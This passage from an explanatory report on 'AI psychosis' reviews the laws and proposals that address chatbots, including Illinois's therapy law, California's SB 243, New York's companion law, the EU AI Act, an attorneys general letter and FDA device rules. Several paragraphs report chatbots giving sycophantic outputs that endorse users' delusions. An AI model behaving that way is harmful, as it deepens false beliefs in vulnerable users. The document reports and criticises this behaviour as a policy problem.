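No trial has tested any of this with chatbot users, but indirect evidence supports involving families. In a 2010 review of schizophrenia trials, Fiona Pharoah and colleagues found that programmes that taught relatives about the illness and how to handle problems together cut relapses by almost half, though many of the trials were of poor quality.

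### What the law requires

Psychologists are pushing for safeguards for vulnerable users, according to the American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026). Several US states have passed laws on chatbots, but most concern suicide, minors or professional licensing.

| Rule | Main requirement | Does it address false beliefs? | Have researchers tested the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
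| Illinois AI therapy law | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | Indirectly | No |
| California companion chatbot law | Suicide protocol, AI notices, extra protection for minors | Only the belief that the chatbot is human | AI notices, without benefit |
| New York AI companion law | Suicide protocol, regular AI reminders | Only the belief that the chatbot is human | AI notices, without benefit |
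| State attorneys general's letter | Tests, audits and warnings | Yes, but it is only a request | Warnings, with little benefit |
| US medical-device rules | Evidence that a treatment is safe and effective | Only if a product's trials measure them | Separately for each product |

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it communicate with clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law most clearly applies to a chatbot character that poses as a licensed psychologist. It is less clear how far it applies to a general chatbot that makes no such claim but discusses a user's childhood with them every night. A licence also doesn't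 guarantee that a therapist will avoid suggestion, as the history of recovered-memory therapy shows.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. They must also have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referral to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking, but sets no similar standard for delusions. People harmed by a violation can sue.

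New York's law, in force since November 2025, extends regular reminders to adults. AI companions must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. Companions also need a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. A bill from the 2025–26 session, S9051B, would prohibit companion features that the state considers unsafe for minors.

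The European Union also relies on disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that Article 50 of its AI Act, which requires chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI, began to apply in August 2026. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot designed to mislead, but it is harder to apply to one that became sycophantic through ordinary training.

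The document that deals most directly with false beliefs is a letter from dozens of state attorneys general. In December 2025, they wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, prominent warnings, and notices to users the outputs may have harmed. They also warned that some outputs might already break state laws.

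The evidence for these requests is uneven. Tests can distinguish models that endorse delusions from models that don't, but nobody has shown that the scores predict illness. Warnings about sycophancy had little effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. The evidence would be stronger for a notice that corrected particular claims, but Costello and colleagues' chatbot gave its corrections straight after the falsehoods, whereas a company might not send a notice for weeks.

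Moore and colleagues make similar recommendations, also untested, in Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026). They want developers to test whether models encourage delusional spirals and possibly to flag dangerous conversations automatically, though they accept that flagging raises privacy concerns. They also want clear rules on what happens when a user shows signs of self-harm or violence.

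Medical-device law requires the most evidence but covers the fewest chatbots. In the United States, software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent largely by what the maker claims. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would normally need FDA authorisation, while a general assistant that people use for the same purpose usually would not. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health, including the risks of such devices and how to monitor them. In a trial for authorisation, researchers would normally record suicide attempts and hospital admissions but might not ask participants about new memories.
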